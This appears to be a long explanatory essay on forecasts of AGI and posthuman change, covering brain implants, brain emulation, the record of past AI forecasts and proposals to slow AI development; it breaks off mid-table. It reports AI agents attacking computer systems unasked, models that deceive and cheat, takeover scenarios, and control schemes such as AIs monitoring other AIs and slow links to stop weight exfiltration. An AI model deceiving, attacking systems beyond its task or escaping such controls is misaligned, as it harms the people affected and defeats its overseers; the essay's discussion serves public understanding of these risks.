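Brain implants already work, but they mostly restore abilities that people have lost. In 2024 Musk's company Neuralink gave its first patient, a paralysed man, an implant with 1,024 electrodes. He could move a cursor by thinking, though some of the threads carrying the electrodes later slipped out of place. The same year, researchers at the University of California, Davis, used implants to turn a paralysed man's attempts to speak into text with about 97% accuracy. In 2023 a Stanford team had decoded speech at 62 words a minute, compared with about 150 in ordinary conversation. These implants help patients a great deal, but healthy people can already do better by using a mouse and speaking aloud.

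A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so Neuralink's first implant had one electrode for every 84 million. The bandwidth of neural recordings, which combines how many neurons scientists record and how fast, has increased about a hundredfold since 2008, according to Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. That is one doubling every two and a half years. At that rate, the number of electrodes in human implants would take about fifty years to grow from a thousand to a billion. Progress in people could well be slower, because the trend comes mostly from animals, whose skulls scientists can open and whose genes they can alter to make active neurons glow.

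Nobody knows whether a merger needs a billion connections. It may need far fewer if a small implant can share ideas with an AI in compressed form, as a sentence does. More connections also might not help much. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of Caltech estimated in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that people think and act at only about ten bits a second, even though their senses take in around a billion. If the slow part is the brain's own thinking, a faster connection won't speed it up. Kurzweil's plan would have to add new thinking capacity that the person experiences as their own, and no experiment has come close to that.

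Even if AI designed a brain implant overnight, surgeons or surgical robots would still have to operate on each person, and researchers would have to wait years to learn how the brain reacts to it. Healthy people also have much more to lose from a brain operation than paralysed people do. Kurzweil's capillary robots would avoid surgery because people could swallow or inject them, but nobody has shown that such robots can read and write thoughts in a human brain. Kurzweil advises Subsense, a brain-interface company, so he has a commercial interest in the idea.

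The speed of this path also affects people who don't want implants. Altman wants governments to limit how much smarter than people AI may become, but he doesn't think the limit has to last forever, because "people will get smarter". If safe enhancement takes until the 2070s, the limit would have to last half a century.

The philosopher Susan Schneider doubts that merging with AI would enhance the person who does it. She argues that enough changes may leave somebody else in that person's place, so people who try to enhance themselves may end their own lives without realising it. If she is right, the millionfold minds Kurzweil predicts could arrive on schedule without any of today's humans becoming posthuman.

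### Copying a brain

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, expected the posthuman transition to come from human brains copied onto computers, which he calls "ems". In *The Age of Em* (2016), he guessed that ems would arrive within about a century, and probably before anyone wrote software as capable as a human. Engineers would need a scanner fine enough to record a brain's cells and connections, a working model of each type of cell, and enough cheap computing power. They wouldn't need to understand how the brain produces thought.

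Hanson's forecast starts slowly, but then change becomes extremely fast. A company could copy its best worker a million times and run the copies at many times human speed. Hanson estimated that the economy would double every month or so, and that the whole era might last only a year or two of calendar time. Biological humans would mostly live off their investments. Under this forecast, the world would become posthuman even if no living person had changed.

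His order of events now looks very unlikely, because AI can already finish software tasks that take a person about a week, while brain copying has got only as far as the fruit fly. In September 2026, Januszewski and Jain's *A connectomics milestone* announced a complete wiring diagram of a male fly's central nervous system, which has over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections and took about a decade to map. Six months earlier, the company Eon Systems had shown a simulation of 139,255 fly neurons controlling a virtual body that walked and groomed itself. The simulated fly can't form memories, because nothing in it changes with experience (Nexithon Technologies, *The Fly in the Machine*, 2026).

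People disagree about whether this counts as mind uploading. The neuroscientist Sebastian Seung told The New York Times (2024) that mind uploading was becoming mainstream science, "for a fly, at least". Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, argues that nobody has uploaded a fly. A wiring diagram records how many connections run between two neurons, but leaves out the exact strength and delay of each connection and the electrical properties of each cell. Simulations fill these gaps with guesses, and one influential model gave every neuron the same properties. Several popular demonstrations also trained a flexible AI system on top of the fly's wiring, so the AI may have produced most of the behavior. The simulated fly that played the video game Beat Saber had learned only one track.

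Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the distinction with the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model might imitate the writer very well, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it would probably invent an answer. An emulation would reproduce the processes that caused the writer's behaviour, so it would either remember the event or report that it couldn't. Even the fly simulation falls short of this standard, because a minimal emulation must also be able to learn.

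A human brain has about 520,000 times as many neurons as the new fly map, which is a difference of 19 doublings. The largest verified map had 25,000 neurons in 2020, so its size has since doubled about every 2.2 years. At that rate, a map of a human brain's wiring alone would arrive around 2068. If the trend instead starts with the 302-neuron worm that scientists mapped in 1986, each doubling took 4.4 years, and the same map would arrive around 2109.

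AGI could do much of the work of mapping a human brain. People spent 33 years of combined labour correcting the first version of an earlier fly map. At the same rate per neuron, correcting a human brain map would take about 20 million years of labour. That is impractical for people, but AI might do it easily. The cost of mapping a neuron has already fallen from about $16,500 to $100, partly because AI does more of the tracing. At $100 each, mapping the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are harder to trace than those of a fish.

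Scanning, however, is a physical job. The largest finely mapped piece of human brain is a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole, and researchers had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells when Zanichelli and colleagues wrote. Imaging a similar piece of mouse brain took several electron microscopes about six months. At that rate, a human brain would take around 700,000 years, so finishing in ten years would require some 70,000 such sets of microscopes, or a much faster kind of microscope. An economy run by superintelligent machines could perhaps build these microscopes, but it would first have to build the factories to make them.

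Recording a living brain may be harder still. Scientists can preserve dead tissue and scan it slowly, but they must record activity while the brain is alive, without overheating it or filling it with wires. The most complete recording of any animal captured about 80% of the neurons in a young zebrafish's brain at once, and most such recordings are too slow to catch each signal. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore want researchers to learn from small animals how structure determines activity, then use those rules to fill in the missing human data. If this works, nobody will have to record a whole human brain, and the date could come much sooner.

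The best survey on the subject suggests a long wait. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) asked 312 neuroscientists when they expected an emulation of each of several species to exist.

| Species | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

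The date of 2125 is approximate because respondents chose from a list that jumped from 2095 to 2125 and then to 2150. Only about one in thirteen of the people contacted replied. They answered in autumn 2024, before AI's recent progress in science, and were not told to assume that AGI would help. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2028 should therefore treat these dates as a guide to how hard the problem is for human researchers, and then consider how much of the work is thinking that AI could speed up.

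A preserved brain may not hold enough information to emulate it. The median respondent gave a 40% chance that an emulation could, in theory, be made using only a preserved brain's structure and general knowledge of how that species' neurons behave. With recordings made while the animal was alive, the figure rose to 62%. Respondents split on the easier question of whether anyone could decode at least some memories from a preserved brain. Their answers clustered around 10% and 75%, so the median doesn't represent either group well.

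### Machines as successors

Machines could also take over without any of this biology. Moravec welcomed that prospect. He thought of robots as humanity's children, who would inherit its culture and eventually surpass it, and he noted that parents don't normally see their children's greater success as a disaster.

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, thinks succession is inevitable. He argued to Patel in September 2025 that humanity has no single government or agreed plan that could stop it, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions, that they won't stop at the human level, and that over time the most intelligent beings will gain the most power and resources. He allowed that the successors might be enhanced humans as well as AI, and urged people to see succession as something to be proud of.

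The last step in Sutton's argument is the doubtful one, because intelligent people often work for less intelligent ones who own the company or command the army. Humans might likewise keep control of the chips and power stations that AI needs. Sutton can reply that such arrangements only have to fail once in the long run. But this argument would work equally well if succession took ten years or a thousand, so it doesn't help predict the date.

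Yudkowsky expects succession too, but sees it as the end of everything people value. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares argue that developers can't precisely choose the goals of the AI they train, so a superintelligence would end up with goals at least slightly different from the ones they intended. Whatever its goals, it would have uses for the energy and matter that people need to live, and people could not stop it. Critics reply that today's models mostly do what their developers intend, and that developers could correct mistakes in small steps. Yudkowsky thinks this approach would fail with a superintelligence, because once it had seized control, it would not let developers try again.

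Anyone who, like Yudkowsky, puts the chance of extinction above 50% has no median date for human enhancement, because they think it will probably never happen. Christiano's estimate of a 10% risk of a takeover within a year would barely change the median date. But if machine successors count as posthuman, Yudkowsky's forecast is among the earliest, because a takeover wouldn't have to wait for survival trials or brain scanners.

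### The same AGI date, forty years apart

The table shows what the forecasts imply if AGI arrives in 2030. The Kurzweil rows keep the number of years between his predicted dates, though he bases those dates on long-run growth in computing.

| Forecast | What it means for people | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Nobody survives to be enhanced | Soon after superintelligence |
| Kurzweil's escape velocity | Medicine cancels each year of ageing | 2033 |
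| Amodei's compressed century | Very long lives, perhaps to 150 | 2035–2040 |
| Kurzweil's merger | Brains work as one with computers | 2046 |
| Trends in brain mapping | A wiring diagram of one human brain | 2068–2109 |
| Neuroscientists' median | One emulated human | About 2125 |

Even forecasters who agree on the path can give dates decades apart. Ruth and Omar, the invented forecasters who disagreed about the meaning of AGI, might now agree that it will arrive in 2030 and that longer lives will be the first big change. Ruth expects superintelligence a year later, then five years to develop and test treatments that reverse ageing, and six more for most people in positions of power to take them. She therefore expects a posthuman world in 2042. Omar expects superintelligence to take ten years, treatments that only slow ageing to take another twenty, and caution, cost and politics to delay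 their spread by twenty more. He therefore expects a posthuman world in 2080.

Only nine of the 38 years between them come from disagreement about how fast AI improves itself. The other 29 come from disagreement about how bodies respond to treatment and how quickly people accept it, so METR's findings at Anthropic could completely convince Omar about superintelligence without changing his posthuman date of 2071.

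## How accurate have past forecasts been?

By most definitions of AGI, every forecast whose date has passed was too early. Since about 2021, forecasts of narrower achievements, such as passing a test or solving a problem, have mostly been too late, in one case by 28 years.

### Twenty years away

In 1950 Alan Turing predicted that by about 2000 a computer would pass for human in 30% of short typed conversations. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, where the field got its name, thought ten people could make a significant advance in one summer. Herbert Simon, who attended, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Two years later Marvin Minsky, another participant, predicted that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation.

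In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) studied 95 predictions, made since 1950, of when human-level AI would arrive. Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year, using the midpoint of any range. The predictions often differed by fifty years, but they most commonly put human-level AI about twenty years after the prediction was made. Of the 62 predictions classed as expert, 21 put it 16 to 25 years ahead. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern.

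A cynical explanation for why researchers keep predicting AGI in twenty years is that this is soon enough to make their work sound important, but too far off for anyone to prove them wrong during their current careers. Repeating the forecast could also be reasonable. If the chance of a breakthrough is about 3.4% every year, the median wait is twenty years no matter how long people have already waited. At that rate, there is a one in eight chance that sixty years would pass without AGI, so the long wait is evidence against a constant 3.4% chance but doesn't rule it out.

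The study's most quoted finding, that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, came from a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that Armstrong and Sotala had misread a column recording how each person reached a prediction as a column recording who was an expert. Kurzweil, Moravec and Good were each counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong recounted with better categories. He found that 54% of the predictions by people working specifically on AGI fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% of those by other AI researchers. The cluster is real, but much of it comes from people who had chosen to work on AGI, who are the most likely to think it is close.

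According to another popular theory, the "Maes-Garreau law", forecasters place AGI just before their expected deaths, in time for it to save them. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions. Only 12 dates (22%) fell within five years of the expected death, so the data don't support the theory.

Vinge's 1993 forecast of superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030 shows how much the scoring method matters. Vinge was right that it wouldn't arrive before 2005, and his window has four years left. Armstrong's midpoint rule would reduce his range to 2017, 24 years after he wrote, and make the forecast look like another failure from the usual cluster.

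Moravec's hardware forecast was slightly pessimistic. Supercomputers reached his ten trillion operations a second soon after 2000, several years earlier than he predicted, but human-level AI didn't come with them. Armstrong and Sotala explain such failures by distinguishing grind from insight. People are fairly good at predicting how long a large amount of ordinary work will take, but they can't predict when someone will have a new idea. An argument from computing power therefore works only if AGI needs no new ideas. Their example of an insight with an unpredictable date was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which came in November 2026 with AI's help.

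### When forecasters were too slow

*AI forecasting one year in* reports that professional forecasters who were paid for accuracy predicted in August 2021 that the best AI model in June 2022 would score 12.7% on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. The best model scored about 50%. An analysis from Open Philanthropy found that forecasters in a Metaculus tournament with prize money also underestimated progress on benchmarks, but overestimated growth in computing power, in the number of research papers and, to a lesser extent, in economic measures.

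In October 2026 Todd scored forecasts from the previous 18 months, including his own. He had joined the LEAP panel in August 2025 and was more bullish than most of its members.

| What they forecast | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems (Todd) | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, competitive programming (Todd) | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
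| METR's 80% time horizon (most LEAP forecasters) | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help (most LEAP forecasters) | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a problem like the Millennium problems (AI researchers) | About 2054 | September 2026 |

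The forecast in the last row was the least accurate. In December 2024, the researchers expected the milestone to take about thirty years, but it took less than two. Todd himself had put the chance of it happening by the end of 2027 at 7%. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted it would come so soon, and Marcus had called his forecast "pure fantasy".

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. He also misjudged how scores rise. On a benchmark where progress is steady, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much improvement as going from 10% to 20%, so a model with a low score can be closer to doing well than it appears.

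He did better on other questions. He expected an 80% time horizon of six hours by the end of 2026, which looked on track in October. He and most other forecasters also correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. He may even have been too optimistic about revenue, since his median forecast for the leading companies was $225 billion by the end of 2026.

Other groups also did well on benchmarks. Respondents to the survey that Epoch AI reviewed gave a median forecast of 40% for the best FrontierMath score at the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7%. Their forecasts were 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, and 7 points too high on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs. Much of their success on FrontierMath was due to timing. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 24%, when the previous best was 2%. *How 2025 AI Forecasts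 Fared So Far* shows that people who answered before the announcement gave a median forecast for the end of 2025 that was below o3's score. Some forecasters may therefore look more accurate than others only because they answered a few weeks later.

The record looks better still over a longer period. In 2016, 352 AI researchers predicted when AI would reach each of 32 milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked the predictions after ChatGPT's release and judged that, taken together, they were "just right". By then, AI could write school essays but still couldn't fold laundry or master the video game Angry Birds.

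### Musk, Amodei and other bold predictions

Musk's forecast date for superhuman AI has slipped by roughly a year every year. He first gave a date of the end of 2025, then predicted in 2025 that digital superintelligence would arrive that year or, failing that, "next year for sure", and later forecast superhuman AI for the end of 2027. The deadline for his 2025 prediction is a few weeks away.

In March 2025 Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly collection of graded forecasts, marks this false. Anthropic's official forecast, which is still open, is that by late 2026 or early 2027 AI will match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and be able to work on its own for days or weeks. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Ryan Greenblatt put the chance of this at about 6%, though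 he gave the company some credit for making a forecast at all. AI's results in mathematics and on week-long software tasks have brought part of Anthropic's description closer than he probably expected, but matching Nobel Prize winners in "most disciplines" still looks far off, and the deadline is a few months away.

Greenblatt's caution made him less accurate elsewhere. In 2025 he expected AI to reach a two-week time horizon around the start of 2028. GPT-6 Astra reached about one working week in September 2026. At the current pace, AI will reach two weeks in early 2027, a year earlier than he expected.

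AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent predictions by September, and only one had come true. That one was Yudkowsky's bet with Christiano that AI would earn a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The four misses were Amodei's forecast about code, Musk's forecast for 2025, Altman's forecast that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and Hinton's 2016 forecast that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years.

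The AI Forecast Ledger is a little unfair to Hinton. It marks him wrong because the number of American radiologists rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023, but he was predicting what AI would be able to do, and hospitals could keep hiring radiologists even if AI read scans better. However, Hinton also said that people should stop training as radiologists, and anyone who followed that advice gave up a good career.

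The ledger's success rate of one in five is compatible with Todd's finding that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. The ledger records whether a prediction came true by its deadline, while Todd considers how far off it was. He suggests that if leaders said something would happen in six months, a reader who allowed six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

The choice of deadline can reverse the ranking of two forecasts. In 2024 a forecaster named Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium problem in 2025. *2025 in AI predictions* marks him wrong, and he was, by nine months. The researchers who said 2054 were wrong by 28 years, yet they would have scored far better on the question "Will it happen by the end of 2025?" If they had said 2%, the usual penalty, which is the square of the error, would be 0.0004 for them and 0.36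 for McLau. If the deadline were the end of 2026 instead, and McLau had said 75% and the researchers 3%, his penalty would be 0.06 and theirs 0.94.

Sceptics also have a mixed record. Marcus was badly wrong about Schmidt, but he correctly predicted that no single system would complete more than four of ten hard tasks by the end of 2025. He had agreed on the tasks with the policy researcher Miles Brundage.

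### Grading AI 2027

Kokotajlo had a good reputation as a forecaster before *AI 2027*. In 2021 he published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story about AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says he got almost all of it right and lists some misses. He expected America to restrict chip exports to China in 2024 and AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened earlier, in 2022. The wave of AI propaganda he expected hadn't appeared. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, also co-wrote *AI 2027*, so he isn't a neutral judge, but the misses he lists are specific.

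In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (February 2026) compared the AI 2027 scenario with actual events. For each measurable prediction, they estimated how fast reality was moving relative to the scenario. The overall pace was about 65% of the scenario's, and most of the predictions without numbers were on track.

| Prediction | In the scenario | In reality |
|---|---|---|
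| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The scenario has AI beginning to take over its own research at the start of 2027, about 21 months after publication, and reaching superintelligence by the end of that year. At 65% of that pace, the 21 months become 32, so AI would begin taking over research in late 2027 and reach superintelligence around mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo pushed these dates back to mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expected companies' computing power and workforces to grow more slowly.

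The grade is less precise than it sounds. Averaging the individual predictions, instead of first grouping them by type, raises the pace from about 65% to 75%. For METR's time horizon, the pace was 1.04 against a typical run of the authors' 2025 model but 0.66 against the curve they published, which contained a mistake. The prediction for AI's contribution to research also scored badly, mainly because the authors had since lowered their estimate of its starting level.

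By August, Lifland and colleagues put the pace of progress at 70–90% of the scenario's. Some of the rise may come from a change in which predictions they counted, since they had dropped the mid-2025 benchmark scores, including the miss on SWE-bench. But revenue had clearly overtaken the scenario. *AI 2027* has the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, and Todd puts Anthropic's real figure at around $65 billion. The scenario's political predictions had done worse. In it, the Chinese government has merged the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but nothing like that seems to have happened.

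These grades are weak evidence about the part of *AI 2027* that made it famous, the takeoff in AI research that starts in early 2027. Until then, the scenario mostly extends existing trends. Matthew Barnett, whose own forecasts are much slower, predicted in 2025 that the scenario would look roughly correct until around 2029, and that US economic growth wouldn't exceed 15% in any year up to then. If people on both sides expect the early chapters to be accurate, that accuracy isn't evidence for either side's view of the later ones.

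### Responsive or just noisy?

*AI 2027* was written by forecasters who have often changed their dates. The table shows their medians for TED-AI, as the AI Futures Project reconstructed them. The April 2026 figures apply the shift of about a year and a half that the group announced that month.

| When stated | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | – |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
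| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Both men then moved their forecasts earlier again in November. Newspapers focused mostly on the 2025 shifts to later dates, which were small compared with the earlier changes. Kokotajlo's median moved more than forty years earlier between 2018 and 2022, and Lifland's moved nearly thirty years earlier between 2021 and 2025.

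Some reports also got the dates wrong. Voss (2026), in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, wrote on 12 October that Kokotajlo had moved his median for AGI from 2027 to 2034 in January. His median had moved from 2028 to December 2030. The 2034 figure almost certainly comes from a run of the group's model that used Lifland's middle value for every input, and refers to superintelligence, a harder milestone than AGI. That run produced an Automated Coder in May 2031 and superintelligence in July 2034, and Voss gives almost the same pair of dates. The figure was also nine months out of date, so readers of the October headline would have thought Kokotajlo was moving his forecast later when he was moving it earlier.

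Forecasters can have good reason to change their forecasts often, and one who never moved during 2025 and 2026 would have been ignoring a lot of evidence. But the changes shouldn't be predictable, and a well-founded forecast should swing only a limited amount. Suppose someone gives even odds that AGI will arrive before 2030. If her probabilities are sound, the squares of all her later changes should add up, on average, to 0.25 by the time she learns the answer. A single change from 50% to 100% adds exactly 0.25. Each swing between 40% and 60% adds 0.04, so if she swings from one to the other every three months, her total will pass 0.25 in under two years, and she is probably reacting to noise.

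Kokotajlo and Lifland have reversed direction only once, moving later during 2025 and earlier during 2026. Some of their reasons were better than others. In April 2026 they were responding mostly to new measurements of AI. In July 2025 Lifland was partly correcting mistakes in their model, and in November he was reacting to early results from its replacement. The AI Futures Project published that replacement in December 2025, and it predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model did. Much of the delay came from the group's new belief that AI would speed up research less before coding was fully automated. Eleven months after the new model was published, METR's findings at Anthropic pointed to a much bigger speed-up than it had predicted. If METR is right, the group's earlier estimate of the speed-up was closer.

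### From benchmarks to AGI

Benchmark forecasters find out within months whether they were right, and can correct themselves. Todd did this at the end of 2025 and says his forecasts improved. AGI forecasters get almost no feedback because they are predicting something that happens once, and Armstrong and Sotala point out that experts do badly at tasks without feedback. In a later study of five famous predictions about AI, Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh found that experts were generally overconfident and that models did better than unaided judgement. This favours an explicit calculation like the AI Futures Project's over a chief executive's hunch, though someone still has to guess the model's inputs.

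Forecasters' errors on other questions are an unreliable guide to correcting the surveys' AGI dates. If LEAP's members made their forecast of the three-hour horizon in August 2025, they allowed sixteen months for something that took eight. Halving the wait for AGI would move the panel's median from 2050 to about 2038. But the researchers who expected to wait thirty years for a Millennium problem were wrong by a factor of about 17. Dividing their field's wait for HLMI by 17 would move its date from 2047 to early 2025, when no machine could do every human task.

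Forecasters badly underestimated AI progress in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, but they were about right on GDP and employment, so no single correction works for all their forecasts. The date of AGI depends on how far the progress in mathematics and programming carries over to work that is harder to check, and no forecast of that has been scored yet.

Past failures don't settle whether today's forecasts are wrong either. People who predicted AGI in twenty years ran little risk of being held to the date, but anyone who now predicts it for 2027 will soon be proved right or wrong. Being tested sooner doesn't make a forecast more likely to be right, as Musk's failed short-term predictions show, but by the end of 2028 there will be far more forecasts whose accuracy can be checked.

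## What do short and long timelines ask of governments and companies?

A government could wait until the end of 2028 to see which forecasters were right. If AGI is coming in 2050, the government would lose very little by waiting and might avoid expensive mistakes. But if AI takes over AI research in 2027, the government would start a year too late. People who expect AGI within a few years therefore mostly want to slow AI down, while those who expect it to take decades mostly want to prepare the rest of society for it.

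### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, from July 2026, is probably the most detailed programme for short timelines. In this scenario, superintelligence is on course to arrive in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments agree to slow down and it arrives in 2040. The group calls the agreement Plan A and describes it as "a recommendation, not a prediction".

The two governments don't trust each other, so the agreement has to work even if both try to cheat. In the plan that Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes, the governments first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies can design and a few factories can make. They then trace the chips that already exist. Most are in data centres the size of small cities, which are hard to hide, and sales records lead to most of the others. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors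 could find 98.5% of existing chips. Both governments move their chips to licensed sites, where the other side's auditors can check what the computers are doing. The monitoring technology would take one to two years to get ready.

In the early 2030s, companies train stronger models under a capability limit that both countries raise at the same time. In the mid-2030s, they stop at about the level of the best human minds and put billions of these AIs to work on alignment and other problems. The AIs stay in guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and AIs from other companies and countries monitor them, so nobody has to assume they are trustworthy. Around 2040, if researchers are very confident that AI is aligned, governments give it the final say over matters such as launching nuclear weapons, while people keep control of ordinary policy. Superintelligence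 follows soon afterwards, though Scott Alexander, who wrote the Astral Codex Ten post and a little of Plan A, would wait until 2100 if necessary.

Only people who expect an intelligence explosion would call this slow. The economy grows by double-digit and then triple-digit percentages each year. Every American gets a dividend worth $25,000 in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for a steep fall in prices. Cowen, who expects growth of about 2.5%, would presumably find this cautious scenario as hard to believe as the reckless one.

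The authors don't want a longer delay because they doubt the agreement would survive it. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026. Another reason to keep the delay short is that inspectors would miss some chips. The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project using the hidden 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

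That figure must depend heavily on how fast algorithms improve. A project with 1.5% of a country's chips has one sixty-seventh of the country's computing power, so it would need six doublings in the efficiency of algorithms to match the country's original capacity. That would take twelve years if efficiency doubles every two years, or four years if it doubles every eight months.

### Is it enough to control the chips?

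Several critics focused on this weakness when the AI Futures Project announced the plan on the forum LessWrong. Plan A would make research ideas public so that outsiders can check them. One commenter feared that somebody would then publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, which would make counting chips useless. He wanted to require security clearances for researchers and impose criminal penalties for sharing advanced knowledge, as there are for nuclear weapons.

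A defender of the plan replied that it already includes serious attempts to slow down work on algorithms, and that silencing researchers would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another commenter pointed out that secrecy also creates a danger. If Chinese and American officials sit in each other's laboratories, both governments will learn about any breakthrough, and each could run the new AI in secret. This seems right to sceptics of secrecy, since inspectors can find a building full of chips far more easily than an idea.

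Others would restrict the supply of chips much more tightly and let research on algorithms continue. One commenter thought this alone could gain 15 to 30 years. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) combines both approaches. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit how many operations anyone may use to train a model, track chips to enforce the limit, and ban research that leads towards superintelligence. People could keep using today's AI. The AI Futures Project calls this Plan S, and one of Plan A's authors conceded that it "might even be better than Plan A".

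One critic wanted to use a longer delay to make people more intelligent, so that wiser successors could decide whether to build superintelligence at all. The author replied that raising the whole world's IQ by three standard deviations is almost impossible within 30 years and still very unlikely within 60. Waiting for a posthuman population would therefore require a pause several times as long as Plan A's, though a few enhanced researchers might be useful much sooner.

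Plan A also needs both the American and Chinese governments to want it. It assumes that America makes only good decisions, but tries to make China behave realistically. It expects China to agree because China is behind and an enforced tie would suit it. The deal is harder to sell in Washington because America would give up its advantage. According to Axios' *First look*, the authors know that they face a gridlocked Congress and tension with China. Kokotajlo said it was still good to recommend the right policy "even if you think that your audience is probably not going to listen".

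Plan A's timetable has also become a problem. The plan was meant for a world in which superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030, but four months later its authors thought AI would probably be able to replace human AI researchers in 2027. If they are right, the monitoring technology will be ready just after it is first needed.

### A pause, a short delay and a limit

In Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, the AI Futures Project now recommends pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, before negotiating, partly to convince China that America is serious. If China is determined to race regardless, the group says American companies should resume as slowly as they can without losing, while the government tries to slow China down.

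Christiano's pause is narrower. He wants companies to stop improving their algorithms, and Constantin reports that he told an audience, "I think they should stop that right now". They could resume once they had secured their research secrets and their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Otherwise, as Patel summarises his reasoning, China could steal a superintelligence in the middle of an intelligence explosion, and the American companies would then be afraid to slow down even if they saw their own models going wrong. Christiano also thinks that no single current method has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano puts the chance of disaster at 50% if companies proceed as fast as they can.

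Companies could begin this pause without a treaty, which is a big advantage if only a year remains. But a company that stops alone falls behind its rivals, and outsiders can't easily tell whether its researchers have stopped thinking about algorithms.

Amodei rejects a pause as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. But in September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly, because AI was speeding up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems without being asked to. He feared that a similar swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

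He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of stronger ones. It would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive and cheat, so researchers could learn a lot from an extra year or two with them. If he is right, a year's delay is worth more just before AGI than long before it, and people with long timelines have a good reason not to ask for one yet.

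On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and he said no security incident had prompted the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei calls the delay "very substantial", because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

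The AI Futures Project's model, by contrast, predicts that the six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic's researchers keep working during the delay and can start the training run with better methods. Postponing dangerous capabilities by a year would take more than a hundred such delays.

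Both descriptions can be accurate. Anthropic could lose a good deal of its lead through a six-week delay that barely affects when the world gets dangerous AI. The delay's main value is in the security work, which the two-to-three-day figure doesn't measure. If the company makes its weights much harder to steal, it will have done part of what Christiano is asking for.

Amodei's other proposal, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), would slow research more directly by legally requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly better model to improve future ones. An agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic is voluntarily trying a 14-day version. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much such a wait would delay superintelligence. The table adds Lifland's estimates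 for two earlier milestones.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
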